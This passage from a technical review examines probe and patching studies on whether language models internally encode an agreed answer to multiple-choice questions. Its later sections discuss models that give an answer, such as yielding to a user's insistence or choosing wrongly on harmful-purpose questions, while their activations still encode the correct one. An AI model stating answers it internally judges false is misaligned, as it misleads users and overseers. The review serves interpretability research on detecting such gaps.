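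### Moving the signal from one prompt to another

Wong and colleagues next tested whether these signals affect the output. For the per-option signal, they changed an activation only along the direction w that the probe had learned, scaled to length 1:

r_patched = r_corrupted + (w·r_clean − w·r_corrupted) w

If the probe's reading is 2.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run, the patch adds 3.0 times w. No smaller change to the activation would restore the clean reading.

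The two runs give the clean prompt's letter different logits. The outcome measure was faithfulness, which here means the share of that difference that the patch restores. A score of 1 means the patch restores all of it, and a negative score means the logit moved away from its value in the clean run.

There were two kinds of corrupted prompt. One exchanged the correct option's letter with another option's, and the other exchanged the texts. With only two of the options, a question about a white object would look like this:

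| Prompt | First option | Second option | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (A) white | (B) grey | A |
| Moved symbol | (B) white | (A) grey | B |
| Moved content | (A) grey | (B) white | B |

An experimenter also has to decide where each clean signal should go. In a content-aligned patch, the signal from "white" goes to "white" in the corrupted prompt. In a symbol-aligned patch, the signal from option A goes to option A, which is now "grey". Wong and colleagues tried both, and for comparison they also replaced the entire activation at the same places. The faithfulness scores were:

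| Model and corrupted prompt | Probe direction, symbol-aligned | Probe direction, content-aligned | Whole activation, symbol-aligned | Whole activation, content-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, moved symbol | 0.870 | −0.01 | 0.937 | 1.02 |
| Llama, moved content | 0.747 | −0.281 | 0.178 | 0.702 |
| Qwen, moved symbol | 0.450 | 0.047 | 0.717 | 0.760 |
| Qwen, moved content | 0.380 | −0.003 | 0.910 | 0.713 |

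Symbol-aligned patches along the probe direction restored much of the clean answer, while content-aligned patches restored almost none of it. Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal is coupled to the letter and may help the model connect the winning option with its label. This coupling would count against a shared answer state, since a signal tied to letters is an artifact of the format.

The formula allows a more favourable interpretation, in which w·r measures only how correct an option is, whatever its letter. "White" would then have the same high score in the clean and corrupted prompts. A content-aligned patch would replace one high score with another, so it would add almost nothing to the activation and could not change the output. A symbol-aligned patch would give the high score to "grey" and the low score to "white". If the model uses these scores, it should then choose "grey",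 whose letter, A, is the clean answer. A letter-independent measure of correctness would therefore produce the same contrast between near-zero and high values. Llama's score of −0.281 fits this interpretation less well, perhaps because an option's score also depends somewhat on its position in the list. Comparing the probe's readings for the same option in both prompts would show how much the content-aligned patches changed.

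The results for whole activations are consistent with this. When the letters had moved, copying the whole state of "white" from the clean run to "white" in the corrupted run restored the clean answer in Llama almost exactly, at 1.02. The score for correctness hardly differed between the two runs, so the patch must have carried something else, probably a record that this option used to be A. The state at the end of an option would then hold both the option's letter and an assessment of the option, with the assessment mostly along one direction.

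On either interpretation, the per-option signal affects the model's output, which the probes alone could not show. Changing one direction at the ends of the options moved the output most of the way to another letter in Llama and a little less than half of the way in Qwen.

### No effect at the end of the options

The same method gave a different result for the four-way winner signal. Its probe has four rows of weights, so Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that lies in the space spanned by those rows:

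r_patched = r_corrupted + P(r_clean − r_corrupted)

The matrix P keeps only what the winner probe can read. Faithfulness was negligible at the end of the options, even though the probe could read the winner there. It rose sharply at the open bracket, the last token before the answer, and exceeded 1, which means the clean letter received a higher logit than in the clean run.

Half of this null result was predictable. If only the letters move, "white" is the first option in both prompts, so a state that encodes "first" is the same in both runs and patching it changes nothing. The real test is the prompts with moved contents, where the winner is first in the clean prompt and second in the corrupted one. There, the patch should make the state at the end of the options encode "first" again. If the model had already picked the option recorded in this state, it should then have answered A. It did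 not, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses this record of the winner.

This considerably weakens the claim that models commit to an option early. A summary of the options' scores might form at the last line break even if nothing later depends on it.

Wong and colleagues accept that the early signals "are not, by themselves, the control variables" that determine the output letter. In their account, the model evaluates the options as it reads them and stores the results at the line breaks. The answer prefix then prompts it to turn these results into a single representation that controls the letter. They also caution against comparing the two patching experiments too closely, because one changed a single direction and the other a larger space. Their reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original claim. It supports early evaluation of the options, but the model could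 decide between them as late as the answer prefix. The null result doesn't rule out an early decision either, since patching one position has no effect if the model has the same information elsewhere.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism that would explain both results. They gave models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families factual questions with four options, and added a passage that argued for a wrong one. They then looked for components that would restore the correct answer when their activations were replaced with those from a run without the passage. A few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In Llama, one head in layer 17 was dominant.

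This head copies information from whichever option it attends to, and does not appear to work out the answer itself. At the last token, Sun and colleagues found little trace of the four options in the main directions of variation just before the head acted, but four distinct clusters just after. Restoring only the head's attention pattern, without changing the information available at the options, raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output.

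What the head attends to depends largely on one number per option. Sun and colleagues approximated the attention score of option j as a product:

score of option j ≈ (u_q·r_last) × c × (u_k·r_j)

In this formula, r_last is the activation at the last token, r_j is the activation at option j, and u_q and u_k are fixed directions. The first factor and the constant c are positive and the same for all four options, so the ranking depends only on u_k·r_j. When the researchers raised this quantity in the head's input at the end of any one of the four options, the model selected that option more often. Random directions had negligible effects.

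If the models in the two studies work alike, that would explain the patching results. The ends of the options would hold scores, and a head at the last token would compare them directly. Changing a score or the winner at the last token would then change the answer, but a separate record of the winner at the end of the options would not affect it. The match is indirect because the studies used different models and questions, and nobody has shown that the correctness direction and u_k are the same.

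### The correct option and the chosen option

A probe for the agreed answer needs the model's own choice as its label, but Wong and colleagues do not clearly separate that choice from the correct answer. They describe the per-option probe as predicting the option the model will select, but define its label as 1 for the correct option. They say the winner probe predicts the symbol the model outputs, but they label each prompt with the index of the correct option. In explaining top-1 accuracy, they equate "the true correct option" with the model's output.

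A probe for the correct answer can't be distinguished from a probe for the model's choice on questions that the model answers correctly. If a model is right on 90% of ARC-Easy, only about 24 of the roughly 237 questions in the held-out tenth of the data would separate the two. A probe that perfectly tracked the correct answer would score 90% against the model's choice, and vice versa. The colour task helps little, because models that can copy a colour and find its label make hardly any errors. The probe's accuracy on the model's consistent errors would be more informative.

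The interventions are less exposed to this problem because they measure changes in the output. A direction found with labels for correctness influenced which letter the model favoured. But part of that direction could still track the truth while another part tracks the model's preference.

A misleading passage can make a model choose a wrong option that it rejects without the passage, so the model's choice can be separated from the correct answer. In the cases that Sun and colleagues analysed, the persuasive text changed the routing signal u_k·r_j, and the attention heads attended to the wrong option that the model then chose. The signal therefore follows the model's choice, and would not by itself give one answer across neutral and persuasive prompts. A probe for correctness might behave differently on the same prompts.

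### A feature for correct answers

If a model scores each option as it reads it, an SAE might contain a sparse feature for that score. This hypothesized "correct answer feature" is a direction that would be active on the last tokens of an option when the model judges that option correct. An attention head at the end of the prompt would then attend to the option where the feature is most active and copy its letter. Such a feature would be useful for research on agreed answers because it could work for every question, whatever the options are about.

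The best causal evidence for this view comes from a case study in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. They used SAEs on the residual stream to break down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. The heads that brought "B" to the end of the prompt responded to "correct answer" features around 1945. These heads generally tended to attend to such features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

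Kamath and colleagues then weakened these features on option B, and in further trials also injected them into option A or option C. The model's answer changed as expected from the mechanism. The features seem to arise from a combination of others, some for the end of the war and some for 1945 as its date, but SAE reconstruction error hid the details. The demonstration used a single question with one set of letters, so it shows that such a mechanism can operate but not how often it does. The features also seem to fit their name. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that in two-option questions with a harmful purpose, they still favoured the correct option about 93% of the time, although the model gave that option only 48% of the time.

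A less direct result comes from Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* breaks down a steering vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, into a few sparse features. One of them seemed to be active on correct answers. To test this feature on MMLU, the researchers completed each question with A, B, C and D in turn and recorded the feature's activation on the final letter. It was most active on the correct letter 56.1% of the time, while Phi-3 Mini itself scores 68.8% on MMLU.

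This is a remarkably high score for a single feature that came from an unrelated investigation, and three other features did equally well. The comparison with 68.8% is only approximate, because the researchers say they recast the task as a series of judgements between correct and incorrect. The feature classifies an answer that is already in the prompt, which is a different task from choosing one. A model could use this signal to detect a mistake in a given answer without having used it to select an answer.

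The evidence from this feature has other limits. The feature was most active on texts with repeated phrases, and the researchers thought it might be related to copying earlier text. It and the related features were much weaker at recognising correct answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The researchers did not change the feature to see whether Phi-3 would choose a different option. A probe trained on labels might also do better at the same position, so the 56.1% figure does not measure how much information the activations contain.

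The main theoretical objection to a correct answer feature is that information in these models moves only forward. Consider this question:

```
Which of these is the odd one out?
(A) oxygen
(B) copper
(C) iron
(D) gold
```

Suppose a question asks for the odd one out, and option A is oxygen while the other three options are metals. No feature at the end of option A can mark oxygen as correct, because the model has not yet processed the other options. If they were nitrogen, helium and gold, the right answer would be gold. A question about the largest of four numbers is less of a problem, because each option could receive a score that grows with the number, and a later head could compare the scores. The difficulty arises when an option's score depends on later options.

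Prompts that put the options before the question are an even harder case for the hypothesis, because the model processes every option before it reaches the question. Some Llama 3 models still answer such prompts well, and nearly the same attention heads make the largest direct contributions to the answer in both orders. Those heads must therefore be able to select an option without a correctness mark at its end. They could still use such marks in ordinary prompts, where the question comes first.

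Models seem to benefit from seeing relevant information before the options. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) compared prompts that placed a background passage before the question and options with prompts that placed it after them. Accuracy was more than 14 percentage points higher when the passage came first, across a wide range of models and datasets. They attribute the difference to the fact that information flows only forward through the prompt. This fits the idea that models do useful processing at the options themselves and cannot fully replace it later.

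If the model picks a winner after reading the last option, part of the objection no longer applies. At the line break after "(D) gold", the model has seen all four options, so the activation there can encode that the first option wins, even though the activation at the end of "(A) oxygen" could not. Wong and colleagues showed that probes can read a winner at this point in ordinary science questions. They did not test questions like picking the odd one out, where the model has to compare the options at the end, and their patching experiment gave no sign that the model relies on the winner encoded there.

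If the question comes after the options, the model also can't choose the answer at the end of the options. A choice made at the last token can handle both cases, because the model has the whole prompt by then. In the odd-one-out question, the heads at that position could combine correctness marks from ordinary options with a comparison made after the list is complete. A feature that reliably scores one option at a time would then be an input to the agreed answer on many questions. On others, it would be inactive or misleading until the model had seen the rest of the list.

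## The view that probes read the model's own answer probabilities

A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may have learned which answers the model prefers, because the model usually prefers the correct answer on questions it can answer. Yu and colleagues propose a general version of this claim, the Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis, which holds that directions other researchers have interpreted as correctness, safety or social bias instead order answers by the probability the model gives them. They define an answer basin as the set of all outputs that express one answer, and an answer's mass as its value m(a) in the answer measure.

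If probes read the model's own answer probabilities, even a probe trained on correctness labels could find the model's agreed answer, including when that answer is wrong.

The idea grew out of work on semantic entropy, an earlier summary of the answer measure. To compute it, researchers sample many outputs, group them by meaning and take the entropy of the groups, −Σ m(a) log m(a). Entropy is high, and concentration low, when the probability is spread over many meanings. Sampling takes a lot of computation, so in 2024 Kossen and colleagues looked for a way to detect hallucinations with less. They trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations, including activations from before it had generated anything. Yu and colleagues use the answer measure more broadly, to explain what probes for other concepts have been detecting.

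### Two proposed directions

The hypothesis has one part about the moment before the model answers and another about the moment after. At the last token of the question, some direction w_Q should order questions by concentration, the chance that two samples from the model give the same answer. For any two questions q and q′ with different concentrations,

[C(q) − C(q′)] × w_Q·[h(q) − h(q′)] > 0

where h is the activation at that token. The product is positive only if the question with the higher concentration also lies further along w_Q.

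At the last token of an answer, a second direction w_A should order the answers to one question by mass:

[log m(a) − log m(b)] × w_A·[h(a) − h(b)] > 0

Here h(a) is the average activation at the end of answer a. If a model gives oxide a probability of 0.70 and sulfide 0.20, the activation after "oxide" should lie further along w_A than the activation after "sulfide". The same w_A has to order answers by probability for every question, including those about silicon and capital cities.

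These inequalities describe an ideal. In practice, Yu and colleagues train linear probes on some questions and count how often the probes order new cases correctly. As evidence of an agreed answer, the first direction would show how firmly the model favours some answer, but only the second could identify that answer.

### Predicting concentration before the answer

Yu and colleagues used four base models, which had not been trained further as assistants: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. They tested the first claim on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with open-ended answers, and on two multiple-choice benchmarks, BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for safety knowledge.

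For each GSM8K problem, they sampled 64 solutions and counted how many pairs of solutions reached the same final number. For the multiple-choice questions, they assigned the options to the letters in every possible way, averaged each option's logits across those assignments, and calculated the concentration from the averages. They then trained a linear regression on 500 questions to predict the concentration from the last token of the prompt.

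The probes put two new questions in the right order 63 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on GSM8K, at 75 to 78%. The larger Gemma model had the highest scores on GSM8K and BBQ but the lowest on SafetyBench, so size did not help consistently.

On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, the probe read prompts that contained no options, so its signal cannot come from letters or list positions. But the probe's target, how concentrated the model's answers are, depends partly on the options. "Oxide" is easier to choose over "fluoride" than over "silicate", for example. An activation from before the model sees the options cannot reflect that difference, so the probe must be using some property of the question alone.

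Another complication is that SafetyBench questions have two, three or four options. The lowest possible concentration is 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four, so if a question's wording suggests how many options will follow, a probe could use that to rank some questions by concentration without any information about the model's preferences. This does not apply to BBQ, where Yu and colleagues always used two options.

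### Ranking candidate answers

For the second claim, Yu and colleagues appended one candidate answer to the question, as in "Answer: oxide", and read the activation at its last token. The model processed each candidate separately, without option letters or competing answers in the prompt. They trained the probe on pairs of answers to the same question to give the higher score to the answer with more probability mass. The masses again came from the letter logits in ordinary multiple-choice prompts, averaged over different option orders.

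Yu and colleagues trained the most informative probes only on pairs of wrong answers, using the incorrect answers with the highest and lowest probability mass from each of 100 questions. Correctness therefore could not serve as the training signal. On 1,165 new questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions with four options, a probe trained this way on Qwen2.5-7B ordered 80.0% of answer pairs by mass, against 50% by chance. It also gave its highest score to the correct answer on 78.0% of the questions.

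The table shows how often each method picked the correct answer on ARC-Challenge. The baseline picks the answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability given the question. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Text log-probability | Probe, pairs with small mass gaps | Probe, pairs with large mass gaps | Probe, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 55.5% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
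| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 59.8% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 42.8% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 48.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

Training on pairs with a large gap in mass worked much better than training on near-ties, as expected if the probe learns mass. On SafetyBench, the probes trained on wrong answers also beat the baseline, but only by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The probe's 28-point lead over the baseline for Qwen2.5-7B is weaker evidence than it seems. The baseline, text log-probability, is a poor measure of what a model would choose because it also depends on how common a phrase is. A better comparison is with the model's own letter choices, averaged over option orders, because those supplied the training labels. Yu and colleagues do not report how often these choices are correct. If Qwen2.5-7B's choices were correct around 90% of the time, the probe would be an imperfect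 copy of the output. If they were correct less often than the probe's 78%, the probe would have found information about correctness that the choices did not show.

The four-way winner signal that Wong and colleagues found encoded a place in the list rather than the answer's content. This experiment still avoids that problem, because its candidates have no place in a list and one set of weights works for all of them. But the activation comes from a prompt that already includes the answer, and a model choosing among four lettered options might never enter a comparable state.

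### When correctness and preference conflict

Even when a probe's labels mark correctness, the choice of training pairs determines what else correlates with those labels. Yu and colleagues trained two correctness probes, one on pairs from questions where the model strongly preferred the correct answer and the other on pairs from questions where it strongly preferred a wrong one. In both sets, the correct answer had the positive label.

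If activations encode correctness separately from preference, both probes should be able to find it. If they encode only preference, the second probe will learn to give high scores to answers to which the model assigns low probability. It should then do badly on ordinary test questions, where the model usually prefers the correct answer.

The results were closer to the second prediction. In all twelve combinations of four models and three multiple-choice datasets, the probe trained on agreeing pairs beat the log-probability baseline and the probe trained on conflicting pairs fell below it. The labels had the same meaning for both probes, so the relation between correctness and preference in the training data must have affected what they learned. But a score below the baseline does not necessarily mean that a probe learned only to prefer improbable answers. Such a probe should do worse than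 chance, and the baseline was well above chance.

The results for GSM8K were milder. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 worked solutions per problem from an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the agreeing pairs, the correct answer appeared in about 108 samples on average and the wrong answer in one, compared with about 26 and 102 in the conflicting pairs. On 188 new problems, the first probe's top-scoring solution was correct 78.7% of the time and the second's 70.7%.

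A probe that had learned only to prefer rare answers would have trouble reaching 70.7% with a model that is usually right. Part of that score may be automatic, because any probe succeeds on a problem where all 128 solutions are correct. Still, the small difference suggests that the activations after a worked solution contain some information about correctness, even when the model prefers a wrong answer. This result does not fit well with the strict hypothesis that these directions follow only the model's answer probabilities.

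The steering experiment tested whether the model's initial preference could also reverse the effect of an intervention. Yu and colleagues took questions where the model already preferred the correct answer and averaged the difference between activations after correct and wrong answers. They added small multiples of the resulting vector to the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B while it scored answers to BBQ and SafetyBench questions. When the model initially preferred the correct answer, that answer gained more log-probability than the wrong one, but when it initially preferred a wrong answer, the wrong answer gained more.

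A vector for correctness should have raised the probability of the correct answer in both groups. Instead, steering seems to have strengthened whichever answer the model already favored. Suppose steering multiplies every difference in log-probability by 1.25. If oxide starts at 0.70 and sulfide at 0.20, oxide goes from 3.5 times as probable as sulfide to about 4.8 times. If the starting probabilities are swapped, sulfide gains by the same factor. Many changes to a network could have this effect, so a comparison with random vectors of the same length would help show whether this direction is special.

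In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, the average difference vector between correct and wrong answers also pointed in nearly opposite directions depending on which answer the model preferred. Yu and colleagues measured this in a two-dimensional projection fitted to both sets of differences together. Such a projection emphasises the dimensions with the most variation, so two vectors can look opposite in it even if they share a small but consistent component for correctness that it leaves out.

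*Not One Belief* (2026) found similar evidence in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, where the readings of a probe with fixed weights changed with the answer the model kept.

### Whether the result follows from the definition

Yu and colleagues calculate answer probabilities from logits, and logits are themselves linear functions of an activation. One might therefore suspect that their probes had to succeed. In one place, this is true. At the last token before the answer, after the final layer and its normalisation, the logit of each letter is the dot product of the activation r with that letter's unembedding vector u. The log ratio of two masses is then

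log [m(D) / m(A)] = z_D − z_A = (u_D − u_A)·r

The model's architecture guarantees that the vector u_D − u_A is a perfect linear probe for the relative probability of D and A. A researcher who trained a probe on the same activations and found that it predicted the answer probabilities would therefore learn nothing about the model.

The probes for candidate answers read the activation after "Answer: oxide" in a prompt without option letters. They predict the average of logits from other prompts in which oxide was one of four options. The architecture does not require that activation and that average to be related.

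A linear probe is not guaranteed to recover concentration, even at the last token. Four letters with logits 3, 0, 0 and 0 have a concentration of 0.76, and so do four letters with logits 0, 3, 0 and 0. A linear function that assigns 0.76 to both sets must also assign 0.76 to their average, which is 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. But the concentration of that average is only 0.35, because two answers are tied. So no linear function of the logits can reproduce concentration in general. If a direction for concentration exists, either the model has computed something beyond the logits, or the questions differ in some other property that correlates with concentration.

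The success of the candidate probes is thus an empirical finding, though not a very surprising one. Both the letter logits and the activation after "oxide" depend on what the model has learned about silicon, so they should be related under almost any theory. It matters more which of several related properties the direction follows. The experiment with wrong answers shows that the probe doesn't simply separate true answers from false ones, but it might still measure how plausible an answer is. A probe for plausibility would put most correct answers first and rank the wrong ones sensibly. For example, it would rank sulfide above many other wrong answers because sulfide is a better guess about silicon.

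It is hard to separate a model's preference for an answer from the answer's general plausibility by studying that model alone. The conflicting pairs do not solve this problem, because a wrong answer that a model strongly prefers is probably one that many people and other models would also find plausible. It would be more informative to compare two models on questions where they disagree. If model 1 favours oxide and model 2 favours sulfide, a probe on model 1 should choose oxide if it reads that model's own answer probabilities. If the probe predicts model 1's choices no better than model 2's on such questions, it is reading a property of the answers that both models can detect.

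### Question difficulty

Hard questions tend to spread a model's answers out, so a probe for difficulty would also predict concentration. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how much difficulty can achieve without any other information. The setting is the prediction of whether a model's attempt at a problem will succeed. A probe's AUROC over many attempts is a weighted average of two parts:

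AUROC = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of pairs of one successful and one failed attempt in which both attempts are at the same problem. A probe that uses only information about the problem gives both of those attempts the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5, though its overall AUROC can still be very high.

Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. Pairing each success with each failure gives 100 pairs. A probe that gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score, and every attempt at the hard problem the same low score, ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on the 18 pairs within a problem. Each tie counts as half, so the probe's AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although its scores don't distinguish successes from failures on the same problem.

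Bulut found the same effect in real data. On 192,000 outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that ignored the reasoning text predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873. A reconstruction of a published probe on the first four tokens reached 0.849 across all attempts, but fell to chance (0.496) among attempts at the same problem.

This confound is an even bigger problem for concentration, because each question has only one concentration under a fixed set of conditions. Every comparison in the test by Yu and colleagues is therefore between different questions, and they don't include a baseline that predicts concentration from the question's text or difficulty. Their scores of 63 to 78% show that the activations contain something related to concentration, but it could be difficulty.

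The second claim does not have this weakness, because it concerns the order of answers to the same question, and a question's difficulty is the same for all its answers.

### Evidence from question-only probes

The probes most similar to the concentration probe predict correctness from the question alone. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues read the activation at the end of a question, before the model began its answer. They took the average activation over questions the model went on to answer correctly, subtracted the average over the others, and used the difference as a direction for predicting success. They studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained the probes on TriviaQA, a large collection of general knowledge questions. They avoided multiple-choice questions because lucky guesses would have made the correctness labels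 less reliable.

The baselines were classifiers trained on embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model, without access to the activations of the model whose success they predicted. On new TriviaQA questions, they beat the internal direction for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's AUROC was 0.85 and the direction's was 0.80. Within one dataset, then, information about the question was usually enough to predict success.

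When the subject changed to which country a city belongs to, the direction reached 0.73 to 0.88, while the text classifier reached 0.66 to 0.71. This suggests that the activations contain some information about the model's own knowledge that its text embeddings lack. When a model replied that it did not know, its activations tended to lie at the low end of the direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction may also represent confidence, which would be consistent with a signal for how concentrated the model's answer probabilities are.

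The same direction failed on GSM8K, with AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60. Yu and colleagues' concentration probes did best on GSM8K, but they were trained on it. If one direction represented concentration in every subject, a probe trained on trivia should have done better on mathematics, unless correctness and concentration are related very differently in the two subjects. The directions from smaller datasets were also mostly at right angles to one another. Yu and colleagues propose directions "shared across questions", but their evidence on concentration covers new questions from the same dataset, not new subjects.

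Activations also improve on text-based predictions more for some models than for others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four baselines that used the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. These questions were also open-ended. For Qwen3-1.7B on one set of factual questions, the activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less. For Llama 3.2 3B on two other sets, the gain was 21 to 25 points, and 81% of the probe's advantage over always guessing the more common outcome remained when the probe was transferred between datasets. A text baseline that is enough for one model may therefore miss most of the signal in another.

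Simple text features do not always predict well whether a model will answer correctly. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used word frequencies and lengths from questions and answers to predict whether a model's second attempt at a question would be correct. The AUROC was 0.585, only slightly above chance.

### Shared difficulty and signals within a question

A question can be hard for many models even when its text doesn't show it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a definition and asked for the word it described. A model failed if none of its 21 attempts produced an acceptable word. Linear probes on activations from before the model attempted an answer predicted these failures with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of five other models on the same word predicted them better, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93.

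Even the entropy of the model's own sampled answers, which scored 0.73 to 0.81, was a worse predictor than the other models' failures. Some words are hard to recall, and a probe could detect this without detecting anything specific to the model it reads. Xia and colleagues conclude that most of what their probe detects is difficulty that models share.

The comparison supports this conclusion but does not prove it. Five other models with 21 attempts each provide far more data than one activation, so they could predict failure better even if the activation contained some information they lacked. A direct test would add the probe to the other models' failure rates and measure whether the prediction improves. The task also required models to produce the word themselves. When given four options, they could recognise most of the words they had failed to name, so difficulty in naming does not carry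 over directly to multiple-choice questions.

The study closest to the multiple-choice format used a looped language model, which runs the same layers several times on each token. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Kirin gave a model with 2.6 billion parameters logic puzzles in which a statement was true, false or undetermined. The model reasoned in writing and then gave the letter of its answer. Kirin used a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct.

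On 1,164 puzzles, the probabilities of the generated tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.530, and adding the activations raised it by 0.153. Kirin then added six facts about the question to the baseline, including the length of the proof and the number of rules, which raised the baseline to 0.681. Adding the activations now improved it by only 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). This smaller gain does not show that difficulty makes up two thirds of the signal, because one of the six facts was which option was correct. Kirin explicitly makes no claim about difficulty's share.

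Comparing a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle removes the effect of difficulty. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so the activations hold more than a measure of how hard the puzzle is. However, much of the extra information was also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the pairs. The probe and the classifier both seemed to detect when the model was about to rush to a wrong answer.

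A similar test could be run on the concentration probe by keeping the question the same and changing the condition. Suppose one wording of the silicon question gives a concentration of 0.9 and another gives 0.5. A probe that reads concentration should score the first wording higher, while a probe that reads the difficulty of the underlying question should score both about equally. Yu and colleagues average over option orders before they train the probe, which removes this kind of variation. Consistent errors offer another test, because concentration is high even though the question is too hard for the model.

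### Information beyond the output probabilities

If probes read only the model's answer probabilities, they should predict truth no better than those probabilities do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared the two on claims that 15 models had to accept or reject with "Yes" or "No". For each model, they used only the half of the claims on which it was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes trained on truth labels beat the model's own confidence for every model, with median gains in AUROC of 0.18 and 0.30 for two kinds of linear probe. On three other datasets, where the models were usually right when confident, the median gains were only 0.01 to 0.12.

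In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) looked for a correctness signal that could not come from the text alone. They appended "True" or "False" to a model's open-ended answers and trained probes to detect whether the added word was accurate. Correct and incorrect answers received each word equally often, so neither the answer's text nor the added word could predict the label by itself. On TriviaQA, linear probes for three small models reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71, and non-linear probes reached 0.69 to 0.76.

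This design does not remove every shortcut. If correct answers tend to be short, the combinations "short and True" and "long and False" predict the label, and a non-linear probe can learn them. A linear probe can use such a combination only if the model has already computed it, so the lower linear scores are more convincing evidence. They still cannot show whether the probe reads correctness or the model's preference, because the model usually assigns more probability to correct answers.

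The TruthfulQA result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis but does not refute it. Gorbett and colleagues compared their probes with the probability of "Yes" after a single prompt, which can be a noisy measure of the model's preference. An activation might encode the same preference more stably. A probe would have to outperform the model's probabilities averaged over many wordings and formats to show that it contains information about truth that those probabilities lack.

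## The view that models hold an answer they do not give

Suppose a model answers "oxide" when the silicon question stands alone and "sulfide" when the user insists on sulfide. Its outputs show no agreed answer across the two conditions, but its activations might still encode oxide in both, with the user's remark changing only the final output. This possibility is the main reason to look for consensus inside a model, since comparing outputs could not reveal it.

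Detecting "oxide" with a probe on the prompt with the user's remark does not show that "oxide" is the model's own answer. If the probe's training labels marked correct answers, it may have learned what correct answers in that dataset look like, and would detect them whether or not they are the model's own. The activations may also contain "oxide" only as the answer the model would give in another condition, such as when playing a chemist. A model that can imitate many speakers may encode several such answers at once.

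### Training a probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the problem with labels by not using any. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair:

```
x⁺: Does silicon mostly occur as an oxide? Yes
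x⁻: Does silicon mostly occur as an oxide? No
```

The method reads an activation at the end of each text. These activations differ in an obvious way, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each text a probability p of being true. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

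consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. A probe that always gives 0.5 would have a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, so training pushes the probe towards a definite answer. The final score for "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), here 0.85. The losses do not determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one. They used the correct answers only for this choice.

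Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less across prompt wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, about half that of the outputs.

The result closest to showing a hidden answer came from prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. These examples had little effect on most models, but they lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 82.1% on the same model without the examples and 83.8% with them. The activations therefore still contained a signal for the correct answer on questions where the output had changed.

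### Other features that fit the losses

Low losses do not show that a probe has found truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits the losses perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and let a probe give p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

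confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

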